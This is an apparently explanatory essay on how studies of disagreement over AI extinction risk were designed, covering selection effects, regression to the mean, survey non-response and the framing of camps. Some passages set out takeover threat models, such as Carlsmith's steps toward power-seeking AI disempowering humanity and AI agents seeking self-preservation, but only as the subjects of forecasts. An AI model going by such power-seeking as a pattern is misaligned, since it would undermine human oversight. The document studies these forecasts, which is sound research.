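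That argument is weakened by how FRI picked the nine superforecasters. It chose them from those who had debated AI risk in 2022 and given a figure below 1% there, rather than at random. Any superforecaster whom the 2022 debate had persuaded to say 5% could not have joined the skeptics in 2023, so it's less surprising that the remaining ones resisted a second time. The argument still has some force, since more than half of the superforecasters in the tournament ended below 1% and the skeptics therefore weren't drawn from a tiny minority.

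### Why an organiser might still choose the extremes

FRI wanted to know why people disagree, so it made sense to bring together people who disagree a great deal. Two people with estimates of 2% and 4% may differ only because one rounds up, but estimates of 0.1% and 25% almost certainly reflect a real difference in reasoning.

A large gap also makes it easier to rule out explanations for the disagreement, such as skeptics doubting that powerful AI will arrive. When FRI asked how likely AI was to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, the median skeptic said 90% and the median concerned participant 88%. Because the two groups agreed about this, it can't be the main source of their disagreement about catastrophe. But they expected different things to follow. The concerned thought that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045,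 whereas the skeptics' median was 2450.

Cost also matters, because FRI could give 22 people moderated calls and access to outside experts, but doing the same for several hundred would have been far more expensive. If debate had a large effect, this design should have revealed it even with so few people. Halving a gap of 5.8 log-odds is a change of 2.9, which is hard to miss, while halving a gap of 1 is a change of only 0.5, which random variation could easily hide. The 2023 result is decent evidence that eight weeks of debate didn't produce dramatic agreement between committed opponents, but much weaker evidence about small effects or about people with less settled views.

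### Could the estimates have moved without any debate?

Choosing people for extreme answers creates another problem, regression to the mean. In the invented field, someone who answers 25% may really believe 25%, but they may also believe 15% and have felt pessimistic that day, or believe 40% and have felt cheerful. Most people in the field believe a number much lower than 25%, so more people could have overshot to reach it than undershot. When the organiser asks the people who answered 25% again, their average answer will be lower.

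The size of the drop depends on how much of the variation in answers comes from settled beliefs. Statisticians measure variation by the square of the standard deviation, which here is 4 for settled beliefs and 1 for random error. Beliefs therefore account for 4/5 of the total, and a second answer will on average keep 80% of the first answer's distance from the centre. In log-odds, the expected second answer is

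−4 + 0.8 × (first answer + 4).

An answer of 25% is −1.10 in log-odds, which is 2.90 above the centre. Keeping 80% of that distance gives −1.68, or about 16%. An answer of 0.10% is −6.91, and the same calculation gives −6.33, or about 0.18%. The gap between the two people shrinks by 1.16, from 5.81 to 4.65, even though neither has heard from the other side. That is about two and a half times the narrowing FRI observed.

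An organiser who recruited people based on their answers and used the same answers as the baseline could therefore mistake regression to the mean for persuasion. Asking everyone again after recruitment and measuring change from the new answers solves this problem, because the regression happens before the new baseline is set. After that, a camp's random errors are as likely to push its next answers up as down.

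All 22 people gave a new forecast at the start of the project, and FRI used those forecasts as its baseline, so ordinary regression to the mean can't explain the move from 25% to 20%. Earlier forecasts couldn't have served as the baseline, because the tournament had asked a narrower question, about extinction, and FRI had no earlier figures for the concerned participants. One skeptic started at 3% after giving less than 1% in the tournament, though the project's broader question may account for part of that increase. One concerned participant started at 4%, although FRI had expected more than 10%.

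A fresh baseline removes only temporary errors that have faded by the time the organiser takes it. The skeptics gave their new forecasts at least five months after their tournament forecasts, long enough for a passing mood to fade. The concerned gave their first forecasts soon after GPT-4 came out, when some of them may have been unusually alarmed. If that alarm wore off over the next two months, their estimates would have fallen even without a debate. This is only a possibility, but it would fit the fact that six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them.

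### How unstable are these numbers?

Estimates in the invented field had a random error of 1 in log-odds, which is enough to turn an answer of 10% into about 23% or 4%. FRI's survey of the public suggests that estimates of small probabilities can be much less stable than that. When FRI showed respondents the odds of some rare events and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X", their median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

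That is a drop of 13.6 in log-odds, more than twice the gap between the skeptics and the concerned. FRI had changed the format, so the drop doesn't mean that people's answers vary this much from one day to the next. A change of format can't explain movement within the 2023 collaboration if both camps answered the same question in the same way throughout. But the survey does show that people can have a fairly stable feeling that something is unlikely without having a stable estimate of its probability.

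The effect is probably smaller among trained forecasters. In the forum discussion *Are the high risk estimates of AI extinction merely an anchoring bias artifact?*, an FRI employee wrote in a personal capacity that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was likely smaller among the tournament's participants.

However, the 2023 participants' answers weren't always stable. FRI asked them how they would react if, by 2030, AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. When they had about ten minutes to answer, this was one of the developments that would have most alarmed the concerned camp. When FRI asked again and allowed about an hour, the median concerned participant said such events would leave the risk at 17%, lower than the camp's starting estimate. Individual answers this time ranged from 6% to 90%. The reversal shows that extra thinking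 time alone can considerably change a careful person's answer, though these were difficult hypothetical questions and people may well have firmer views on the main question.

With only 11 people in each camp, even modest random changes in individual estimates can noticeably shift the gap between camps. If individual estimates would change over two months with a standard deviation of 1 log-odds unit without any debate, the difference between the two camps' average changes would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance result) of about 0.43. FRI found that the gap between the medians narrowed by 0.47, which could easily happen by chance, especially since medians tend to be somewhat noisier than averages.

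### What a control group would add

The remedy is a control group of people who give estimates at the same times as the debaters but don't debate. The organiser recruits both camps, asks everyone for a new baseline estimate, and then randomly assigns people to debate or wait. If the debaters' estimates move further toward the other camp than the controls' do, the debate probably caused the difference. In 2023, a control group would have shown how much concerned people lowered their estimates just from watching governments react to GPT-4.

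Such a study needs many more people than FRI had. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number in each group is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the changes ÷ effect)².

If the changes have a standard deviation of 1 and the debate moves each person by 0.47 log-odds on average, reliably detecting that effect would take about 71 people in each group, or 142 in all. If FRI had added 22 controls to its 22 debaters, it could have reliably detected an average effect of about 0.85 log-odds or more. A change of 0.85 would move someone from 25% to 12.5%.

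Detecting a change as small as the one FRI saw would take even more people. The gap narrowed by 0.47 because the concerned moved by 0.29 and the skeptics by 0.18, an average of only about 0.24 per person. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people required, to roughly 280 in each group.

Controls cost much less than debaters because they only answer a few questions twice, so an organiser can save money by recruiting more controls and fewer debaters. A study with 50 debaters and about 123 controls would be as sensitive as one with 71 of each, and 21 fewer people would have to debate for eight weeks.

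## Does "superforecasters against experts" divide people by knowledge or by prior belief?

FRI sorted people by credentials in 2022 and by their estimates of AI risk in 2023, but superforecasters supplied most of the low estimates both times. The two sides also had different social circles and assumptions about how AI will behave, though neither difference is clear from the camps' names. So the results don't just reflect a dispute between people who forecast well and people who know about AI.

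### Four ways to draw the camps

An organiser can group people by their forecasting record, their professional knowledge, the estimate they give, or the assumptions they reason from, and the same person can land in different camps depending on the rule. For example, a professor of machine learning who has never entered a forecasting contest might expect AI to remain a tool that people can switch off, and put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. She would have been an expert in 2022 and could have been a skeptic in 2023. An accountant with an excellent forecasting record might expect AI to resist human control, and put the chance of extinction at 20%. He would have been a superforecaster in 2022 and a natural choice for the concerned camp in 2023.

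Sorting people by forecasting record or profession lets an organiser check whether those with a given background see the risk differently. Sorting them by their risk estimates can't explain the estimates, because the estimates define the groups. Sorting them by assumptions comes closest to explaining why they disagree, but it takes a long questionnaire or interview, and the organiser has to guess beforehand which assumptions matter.

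Both of FRI's exercises divided people by a mix of knowledge and prior belief. In 2022 the experts qualified by knowledge, but many had ties to effective altruism (EA), where worry about AI was already common. In 2023 FRI formally grouped people by their estimates of AI risk, but the skeptics included two experts, and several people in the concerned group had strong forecasting records.

### Record and community

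In the 2022 tournament, the experts differed from the superforecasters in forecasting record, knowledge of AI and contact with EA. Any of these differences could explain the experts' higher estimates, and simply comparing the two groups can't show which of them did, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Looking at people who have a forecasting record or belong to the EA community, but not both, separates the two factors. The table uses attendance at an EA meetup as a rough sign of membership and assumes that all 169 participants answered FRI's survey.

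| | Had attended an EA meetup | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | about 8 | about 81 |
| Experts | about 34 | about 46 |

Almost none of the superforecasters had EA contact. Of the 80 experts, 46 had none, but those 46 come from five fields, and only 32 of the 80 worked on AI. The 2023 collaboration was more lopsided, judging by how FRI found its participants. Most were either superforecasters from the tournament or people recommended through EA circles. At most two people, the experts among the skeptics, could represent specialists from outside the EA community, and only the "several" concerned participants with good forecasting records could represent forecasters from inside it.

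FRI collected both the forecasts and the survey answers in 2022, so it could publish the median estimate for each cell. Until it does, we can only estimate roughly how much community could explain. The shares of experts and superforecasters who had attended a meetup differ by 33 percentage points, and the groups ended 2.09 apart in log-odds on extinction from AI. If community were the only cause, and medians behaved like averages, people with and without EA contact would have to differ by 2.09 ÷ 0.33, or about 6.3 in log-odds. That is implausibly large, equivalent to the difference between 0.1% and about 35%. But the 42% attendance figure covers experts in all five fields, and the share among the AI experts may have been much higher, which would make the required difference smaller.

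Even a full table would not show whether people join EA because they already think AI is dangerous. If they do, comparing members with non-members would partly mean comparing high risk estimates with low ones.

### Forecasters with a record and high estimates

Samotsvety (2022), published shortly before the tournament ended, gives forecasts that help fill the nearly empty cell. Samotsvety is a forecasting group whose founders competed as a team on INFER, a forecasting site. They then invited others with very strong records, mostly from the public site Good Judgment Open. A few members are superforecasters. The group also added some strong forecasters through social connections, and acknowledges that this tilted it towards EA.

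Eleven members gave a combined 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The member who collected the forecasts wrote that he had expected a lot of skepticism when the group first discussed the subject, but had found little. So people with an excellent record of short-run forecasts can still give high estimates of AI risk.

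To check for bias, he also calculated a figure for the five members who hadn't been highly engaged in EA before they joined. Their combined estimate was 14%. If we ignore that he dropped the most extreme forecasts before averaging, the other six must have averaged about 38%. EA insiders and outsiders with similar records therefore differed by about 1.3 in log-odds. Applied to the 33-point difference in the tournament, that would account for about 0.43 of the 2.09 gap, or a fifth. If every AI expert in the tournament had been an insider, it would account for a little over half. These are very rough figures from 11 people, but they suggest that community explains some of the gap and probably not all of it.

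The five outsiders put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2100 at 77%, close to the whole group's 73%. AGI here means, roughly, AI that changes the economy as deeply as cheap systems able to replace all human labour would. The outsiders differed more from the group on what would follow. If AGI came by 2070, they saw a 23% chance of existential catastrophe, compared with 38% for the whole group.

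Their 14% is still far above the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%, even allowing for AI takeovers that don't kill everyone. But the five weren't outsiders by the time they answered. They belonged to a group with several committed effective altruists, and some had become more involved in EA since joining. Most members had read a long report on AI risk by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings.

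### How superforecasters rated Carlsmith's argument

Other good forecasters read the same report and gave much lower probabilities. Open Philanthropy funded Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The table compares his original figures with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023.

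| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
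| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate is the median of their individual products, so it can differ from the product of their medians, and here it is higher.

On the first three steps, which mostly concern technology, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith. They thought capable AI was more likely and would be harder to make safe. But they were far more optimistic about what happens when an AI system misbehaves. The fifth step alone lowers their product by a factor of eight relative to his. An AI researcher has no obvious advantage in judging that step, because it depends on how governments, companies and armies respond to a dangerous AI system. Experience in geopolitical forecasting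 might be more useful, although no such event has happened for anyone to learn from.

The last step is partly a question of values. Someone could expect AI to take power permanently and still think the future might go well. Carlsmith gave this as one reason for not deferring to the superforecasters on that step. He lowered his estimate of the risk only somewhat, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and he had already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was.

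When Samotsvety discussed the same report, almost all its members seemed to give at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. The superforecasters' first five medians multiply to about 0.5%. Both groups had good forecasters and worked on the same argument, so forecasting record and exposure to the argument can't explain a tenfold difference. The groups differed in their ties to EA, and each discussed the question internally, which could have made its members' estimates more alike.

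Good Judgment labelled its reviewers as AI experts or non-experts, with at least ten in the expert group. Comparing the two groups would be a good test of whether AI knowledge matters, because everyone in both has a forecasting record. But the headline 1% doesn't allow this comparison, because it combines both groups' forecasts with those of other superforecasters, who added theirs after the reviewers had challenged one another's views as a team.

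### Regrouping the tournament's participants

FRI's own data show how much the results can change when the same people are grouped differently. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, compared all the AI experts with the 20% of them who best predicted other participants' forecasts, the skill that reciprocal scoring rewards. She did the same for the superforecasters. The table gives median estimates for 2100.

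| Group | Extinction from AI | Catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|---|
| All AI experts | 3% | 12% |
| Five AI experts best at predicting others | 0.24% | 3% |
| All superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Sixteen superforecasters best at predicting others | 0.088% | 1.82% |

The best-predicting experts put the probability of extinction at less than a tenth of the figure for experts as a whole, and below the typical superforecaster's estimate. Comparing only the best predictors in each group narrows the gap between experts and superforecasters from 2.09 to 1.00 in log-odds for extinction, and from 1.84 to 0.51 for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity.

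With five people, however, the median is the third-highest answer, so the 0.24% is one person's forecast. The selection may also favour experts who already thought like superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The new groups, like the old ones, may therefore reflect social circle as well as skill.

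Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future. The researchers suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms what they already believe when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. A simpler explanation also fits the data. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it becomes much more capable would give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the end of the century.

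### Who was right about the near future?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

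The groups were less evenly matched on the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
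| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. A reader might conclude that AI experts know more about AI, so their view of 2100 deserves more weight.

The results on climate technology count against the first half of that conclusion. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines captured 10,000. In both fields the experts predicted faster progress, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps specialists generally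 expect a lot from their own field, and AI happened to be the field that moved quickly. There are too few questions to settle this, but errors in opposite directions seem to have partly cancelled out, leaving the two groups about equally accurate overall.

The four AI results are also closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would overstate the evidence because the results were not independent.

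FRI also compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Neither camp can therefore claim that its record in the tournament supports its view of 2100. If FRI had instead formed its camps in 2025 from the most and least accurate participants, the two sides would not have disagreed consistently about AI risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

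### Expecting faster progress and expecting more danger

A superforecaster who admits to having underestimated AI still has to decide how much more dangerous faster progress would be. FRI asked about this in a survey after the tournament. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. When they assumed AGI by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. The AI experts' median went from 2% to 6%. (The second question didn't define extinction, so the increases are approximate.)

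Even when they assumed early AGI, the superforecasters therefore gave a lower estimate than the experts' original one, and the gap in log-odds narrowed by about a sixth, from 2.20 to 1.84. When FRI asked people to assume instead that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate was 1% and the experts' was 3%, which halves the original gap. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, had guessed that around half of the disagreement he saw about AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. Judging by the survey, his guess may be right or much too high, depending on whether "powerful" means AI that causes such rapid growth or just early AGI.

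The rest of the gap must come from something other than the arrival date, such as different assumptions about whether people can control advanced AI. Two studies have tried to group people by such assumptions.

### Tool or agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or training in AI. Most were academic researchers, and the rest included industry engineers and a few AI safety researchers. The survey asked how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and Field looked at which answers tended to occur together.

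Field describes two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own and think talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other see AI as an agent that may come to want self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Professionals with AI expertise didn't fall neatly into one cluster. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. All three groups would count as AI experts in a tournament, so an organiser could raise or lower the "expert" estimate by changing how many safety researchers to invite.

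The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most came from an AI safety fellowship that also supported the survey. The two clusters aren't separate groups of people. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

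Field also asked about knowledge. Nearly everyone knew basic machine learning, but 63% had little or no familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves and gain resources. People who knew the concept were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The safety researchers knew more AI safety concepts like this one but somewhat less about machine learning itself, so "expert" could refer to someone with either kind of knowledge.

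Field suggests that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but the evidence for this is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers, rather than the reading causing the worry. Field gave participants one of four short texts, chosen at random, including a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed, and the type of text made no clear difference. Reading for a few minutes isn't equivalent to years of study, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics just haven't heard the argument.

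### Design or emergence

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for assumptions in the arguments of people who had not been sorted into camps. They used language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has had many guests from AI. The models split each guest's argument into premises and labelled them as facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims or value judgements, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where they contradicted each other.

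In a comparison of 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, the conclusions conflicted in 82% of pairs. Root disagreements are those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. On average, 40% of these concerned cause and effect and 26% concerned forecasts, both well above their share of the premises in the arguments. Only 19% concerned current facts, although such facts made up 39% of the premises. Another 11% concerned value judgements.

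A tournament that sorted people by profession would have put Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy in the same group, because both are AI experts. LeCun is a prominent AI researcher, and Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

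Across all the arguments, people divided mainly over whether AI is designed or emergent. Optimists tended to see AI as something engineers design and can therefore control, while pessimists tended to see it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what its makers foresee. This is close to Field's division between tools and agents, although he used a questionnaire and Koçak and colleagues used recorded speech. Finding similar divisions with such different methods makes it more likely that the division is real.

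The podcast study has its own selection problem, because one host chose the guests. It also relies on language models to fill in premises that speakers left unstated. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one such premise, and speakers left out value judgements more often than any other kind. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for 30 speakers, which helps. Koçak and colleagues also cite FRI's 2023 collaboration as independent support for the view that values aren't the main cause of disagreement. That seems right as a general claim, but the superforecasters gave Carlsmith's last step 40%, against his 95%, which shows that values can still noticeably change an estimate.

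If people reason from different assumptions, they should also want different evidence, and in 2023 the concerned and skeptical camps did. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the best cruxes for the concerned camp mostly involved alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while those for the skeptics involved lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. An answer that would matter a great deal to one camp often would not change the other's views.

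### Agreement about dates

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now follows larger groups in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (FRI, *Introducing LEAP*). In the 2026 round, reported in FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

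In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In the 2026 survey, they gave a slightly earlier date than the experts. On a narrower question, the median superforecaster thinks that by 2028 AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert says 2030. The two surveys used different definitions and had different participants, so the change doesn't show that individual superforecasters revised their views. But the 2026 answers make it hard to describe superforecasters in general as people who doubt that AI will advance quickly.

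The wording of the AGI question may have helped to bring the dates together. It asks when most members of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so everyone is predicting the same verdict, and people with different ideas of AGI can still give similar answers. The question also doesn't cover danger, on which the 2023 camps had stayed far apart even though they agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century.

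## Who volunteers, and how do they differ from those who do not?

However an organiser defines a camp, only people who agree to join can be in it, and they may differ from the people who don't. Researchers call this self-selection, and it can change the result of a debate even if the organiser treats both sides fairly.

### Three filters

To take part, a researcher has to hear about the exercise, apply and be selected. Each step can favour people who already worry about AI. They are more likely to read the forums where the exercise is advertised, and they have more reason to spend their free time discussing the subject. An organiser looking for relevant experience may also prefer people who have written about AI risk, many of whom did so because they were worried.

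These advantages multiply, so the overall imbalance can be large even when no single step looks very unfair. If worried researchers are twice as likely as others to hear about the exercise, twice as likely to apply if they do, and 1.25 times as likely to get a place if they apply, they are 2 × 2 × 1.25 = 5 times as likely to take part.

Organisers know most about the last step because they make that decision themselves. FRI knows how many people applied in 2022, but its contacts forwarded the call, so nobody can count the people who saw it but did not apply.

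### Why referrals bring in shared opinions

Asking a respected researcher for names is a quick way to find competent people. But researchers mostly know others who work on similar problems, attend the same conferences and read the same reports. They also tend to recommend people whose reasoning they admire, and reasoning is easier to admire when it supports a conclusion they already accept.

Suppose 10% of the researchers in a field are concerned about AI, but 60% of a concerned researcher's contacts are also concerned. An organiser who asks concerned researchers for names will get a group that is about 60% concerned. If those people suggest further names, the share falls to about 38%, and after a third round to about 25%. These figures assume that everyone has the same number of contacts and that acquaintance is mutual. Each further round reduces the bias, but an organiser who needs only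 11 people can stop after the first.

Referral also reduces the number of independent opinions, as it may have done in FRI's concerned camp in 2023. A standard formula gives a rough estimate of the loss. If any two members' opinions have a correlation of r, n people provide as much information about their community's average opinion as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent people. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but if it were 0.3, 11 people would provide as much information as 11 ÷ 4, or fewer than three, independent people.

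Invitees can also refer others without being asked. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, drew only 53 responses despite extensive outreach. It suggests that some experts might have forwarded the survey to people outside the original list.

### How a minority can move the median

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 100 are concerned about AI. If 10% of the concerned researchers volunteer for a study and 2% of the others do, the organiser gets 10 concerned volunteers and 18 others. Concerned researchers make up 10% of the field but about 36% of the sample, because they were five times as likely to volunteer.

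Most of the volunteers still aren't concerned, so the median estimate comes from an unconcerned volunteer, but it is near the top of that group's range. If every concerned researcher gives a higher estimate than everyone else, the person who gives the sample's median estimate is more worried than about 70% of the field. In the invented field from the earlier section on the 2023 camps, where answers follow a bell curve around 1.8%, that person's estimate is about 5.6%. The sample's median is therefore about three times the field's, even though everyone answered honestly.

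Recruiting more people in the same way doesn't remove the bias. With 100 volunteers, the median would fall between about 2.4% and 12.5% in 19 samples out of 20. With 10,000, the range would shrink to between 5.1% and 6.1%, still far from 1.8%.

### Asking everyone on a list

Researchers can recruit from a sampling frame, a list of everyone in the group under study, instead of issuing an open call. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, does this for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team writes individually to every author it can contact from leading publication venues. It used two machine-learning conferences in 2016 and 2022, and has since used five conferences and a journal.

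For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts sent 20,066 emails, of which 1,607 bounced, and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the emails that arrived. It collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies, the number that also appears in the title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

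| Survey | Venues | Response rate | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 21% | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2 | 17% | 738 | at least 5% |
| 2023 | 6 | 15% | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| 2024 | 6 | 10% | 1,580 | 10% on the general question |

The general question covers extinction and any "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but opinion may have changed much less. People usually answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents said 10% or more, only just enough to put the median there. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% said 10% or more in 2023,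 depending on the wording. The response rate also fell by a third between the two surveys, so a different mix of people may have replied.

The AI experts who volunteered for the 2022 tournament gave similar figures, starting at a median of 6% and ending at 3%. They were estimating only the risk of extinction by 2100, so they may have been somewhat more worried than the researchers on AI Impacts' list. Still, the similarity is evidence that volunteering didn't select experts with far higher estimates than published researchers generally, though only modest evidence, because most people on the list didn't reply either.

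### Do worried researchers answer surveys more often?

One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk and may never have opened the survey. If so, the results would have non-response bias, meaning the people who didn't reply would have answered differently from those who did.

With a response rate of 15%, the researchers who replied could differ greatly from those who did not. Suppose only a quarter of all researchers would put the risk at 5% or more. If 30% of them replied and only 10% of the others did, the overall response rate would still be 15%, but they would make up half the respondents. The survey's credibility therefore depends on whether its other checks can rule out such a large difference in response rates.

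One safeguard was the vague wording of the 2023 invitation, which described the topic as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't decide whether to respond based on their views about extinction. Some may have recognised the organisers, but AI Impacts found that changing the logos and affiliations on the invitation made little difference to the response rate. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and extinction didn't come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If many researchers had refused to take part because they objected to questions about extinction, more of those who did take part would probably have quit when they reached those questions.

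For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compared respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents and ruled out a large bias from the demographic characteristics it measured. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), invited all 2,652 authors from two conferences. Respondents worked in universities more often than non-respondents and had a lower h-index, a measure of how much researchers publish and how often others cite them. The paper didn't consider the overall bias worrying.

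In 2023, women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Only about one researcher in ten was a woman, so their lower response rate could not have changed the overall results much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Their lower response rate would have made the median too low, whereas critics suspect it was too high. Demographic checks can't establish whether the respondents' views were typical, though, because two researchers of the same sex, country and seniority can disagree completely about AI.

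The best check is to compare respondents by how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject "very little" or "a little" thought had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest. People who had long worried about AI may well have replied more often, and AI Impacts thinks AI safety researchers probably did, but they can't be the reason for the 5% median.

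That doesn't cover people who declined because they found the whole subject silly. AI Impacts knows of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might be 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone invited. Suppose they would all have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents. The median for everyone invited would then be at about the 45th percentile of the actual responses, which AI Impacts reports was still 5% on one of its two sets of extinction questions. Refusals on this scale would therefore hardly change the median, but the poll is too small to establish how common they were.

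An older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to find out what people who decline to take part think. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes a conference speaker who replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to answer. Three did, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average respondent in their group. These answers don't support the idea that people who refuse expect it later, but three is a very small sample, and the other 25 did not reply.

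The checks make it unlikely that the 5% median in 2023 arose because worried researchers were more likely to reply. They are less reassuring about the 10% median in 2024, when a smaller share replied and a small change in who replied could have moved the median. A larger survey isn't necessarily better. AI Impacts compares its 2023 survey with one by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%.

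### Why a debate is harder to fill

AI Impacts asks researchers for about 15 minutes and pays them roughly $50, and most still don't reply. The 2022 tournament required at least 36 hours over several months. Far fewer people will agree to that, and those who do are likely to care about the subject, enjoy forecasting or need the money.

An organiser also can't hide the topic of a debate, because people need to know what they will discuss before committing several weeks to it. Those who dislike the topic can therefore decline at the start. So the safeguards that make the AI Impacts results fairly credible don't show that participants in FRI's exercises were typical.

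### Could personality explain who joins?

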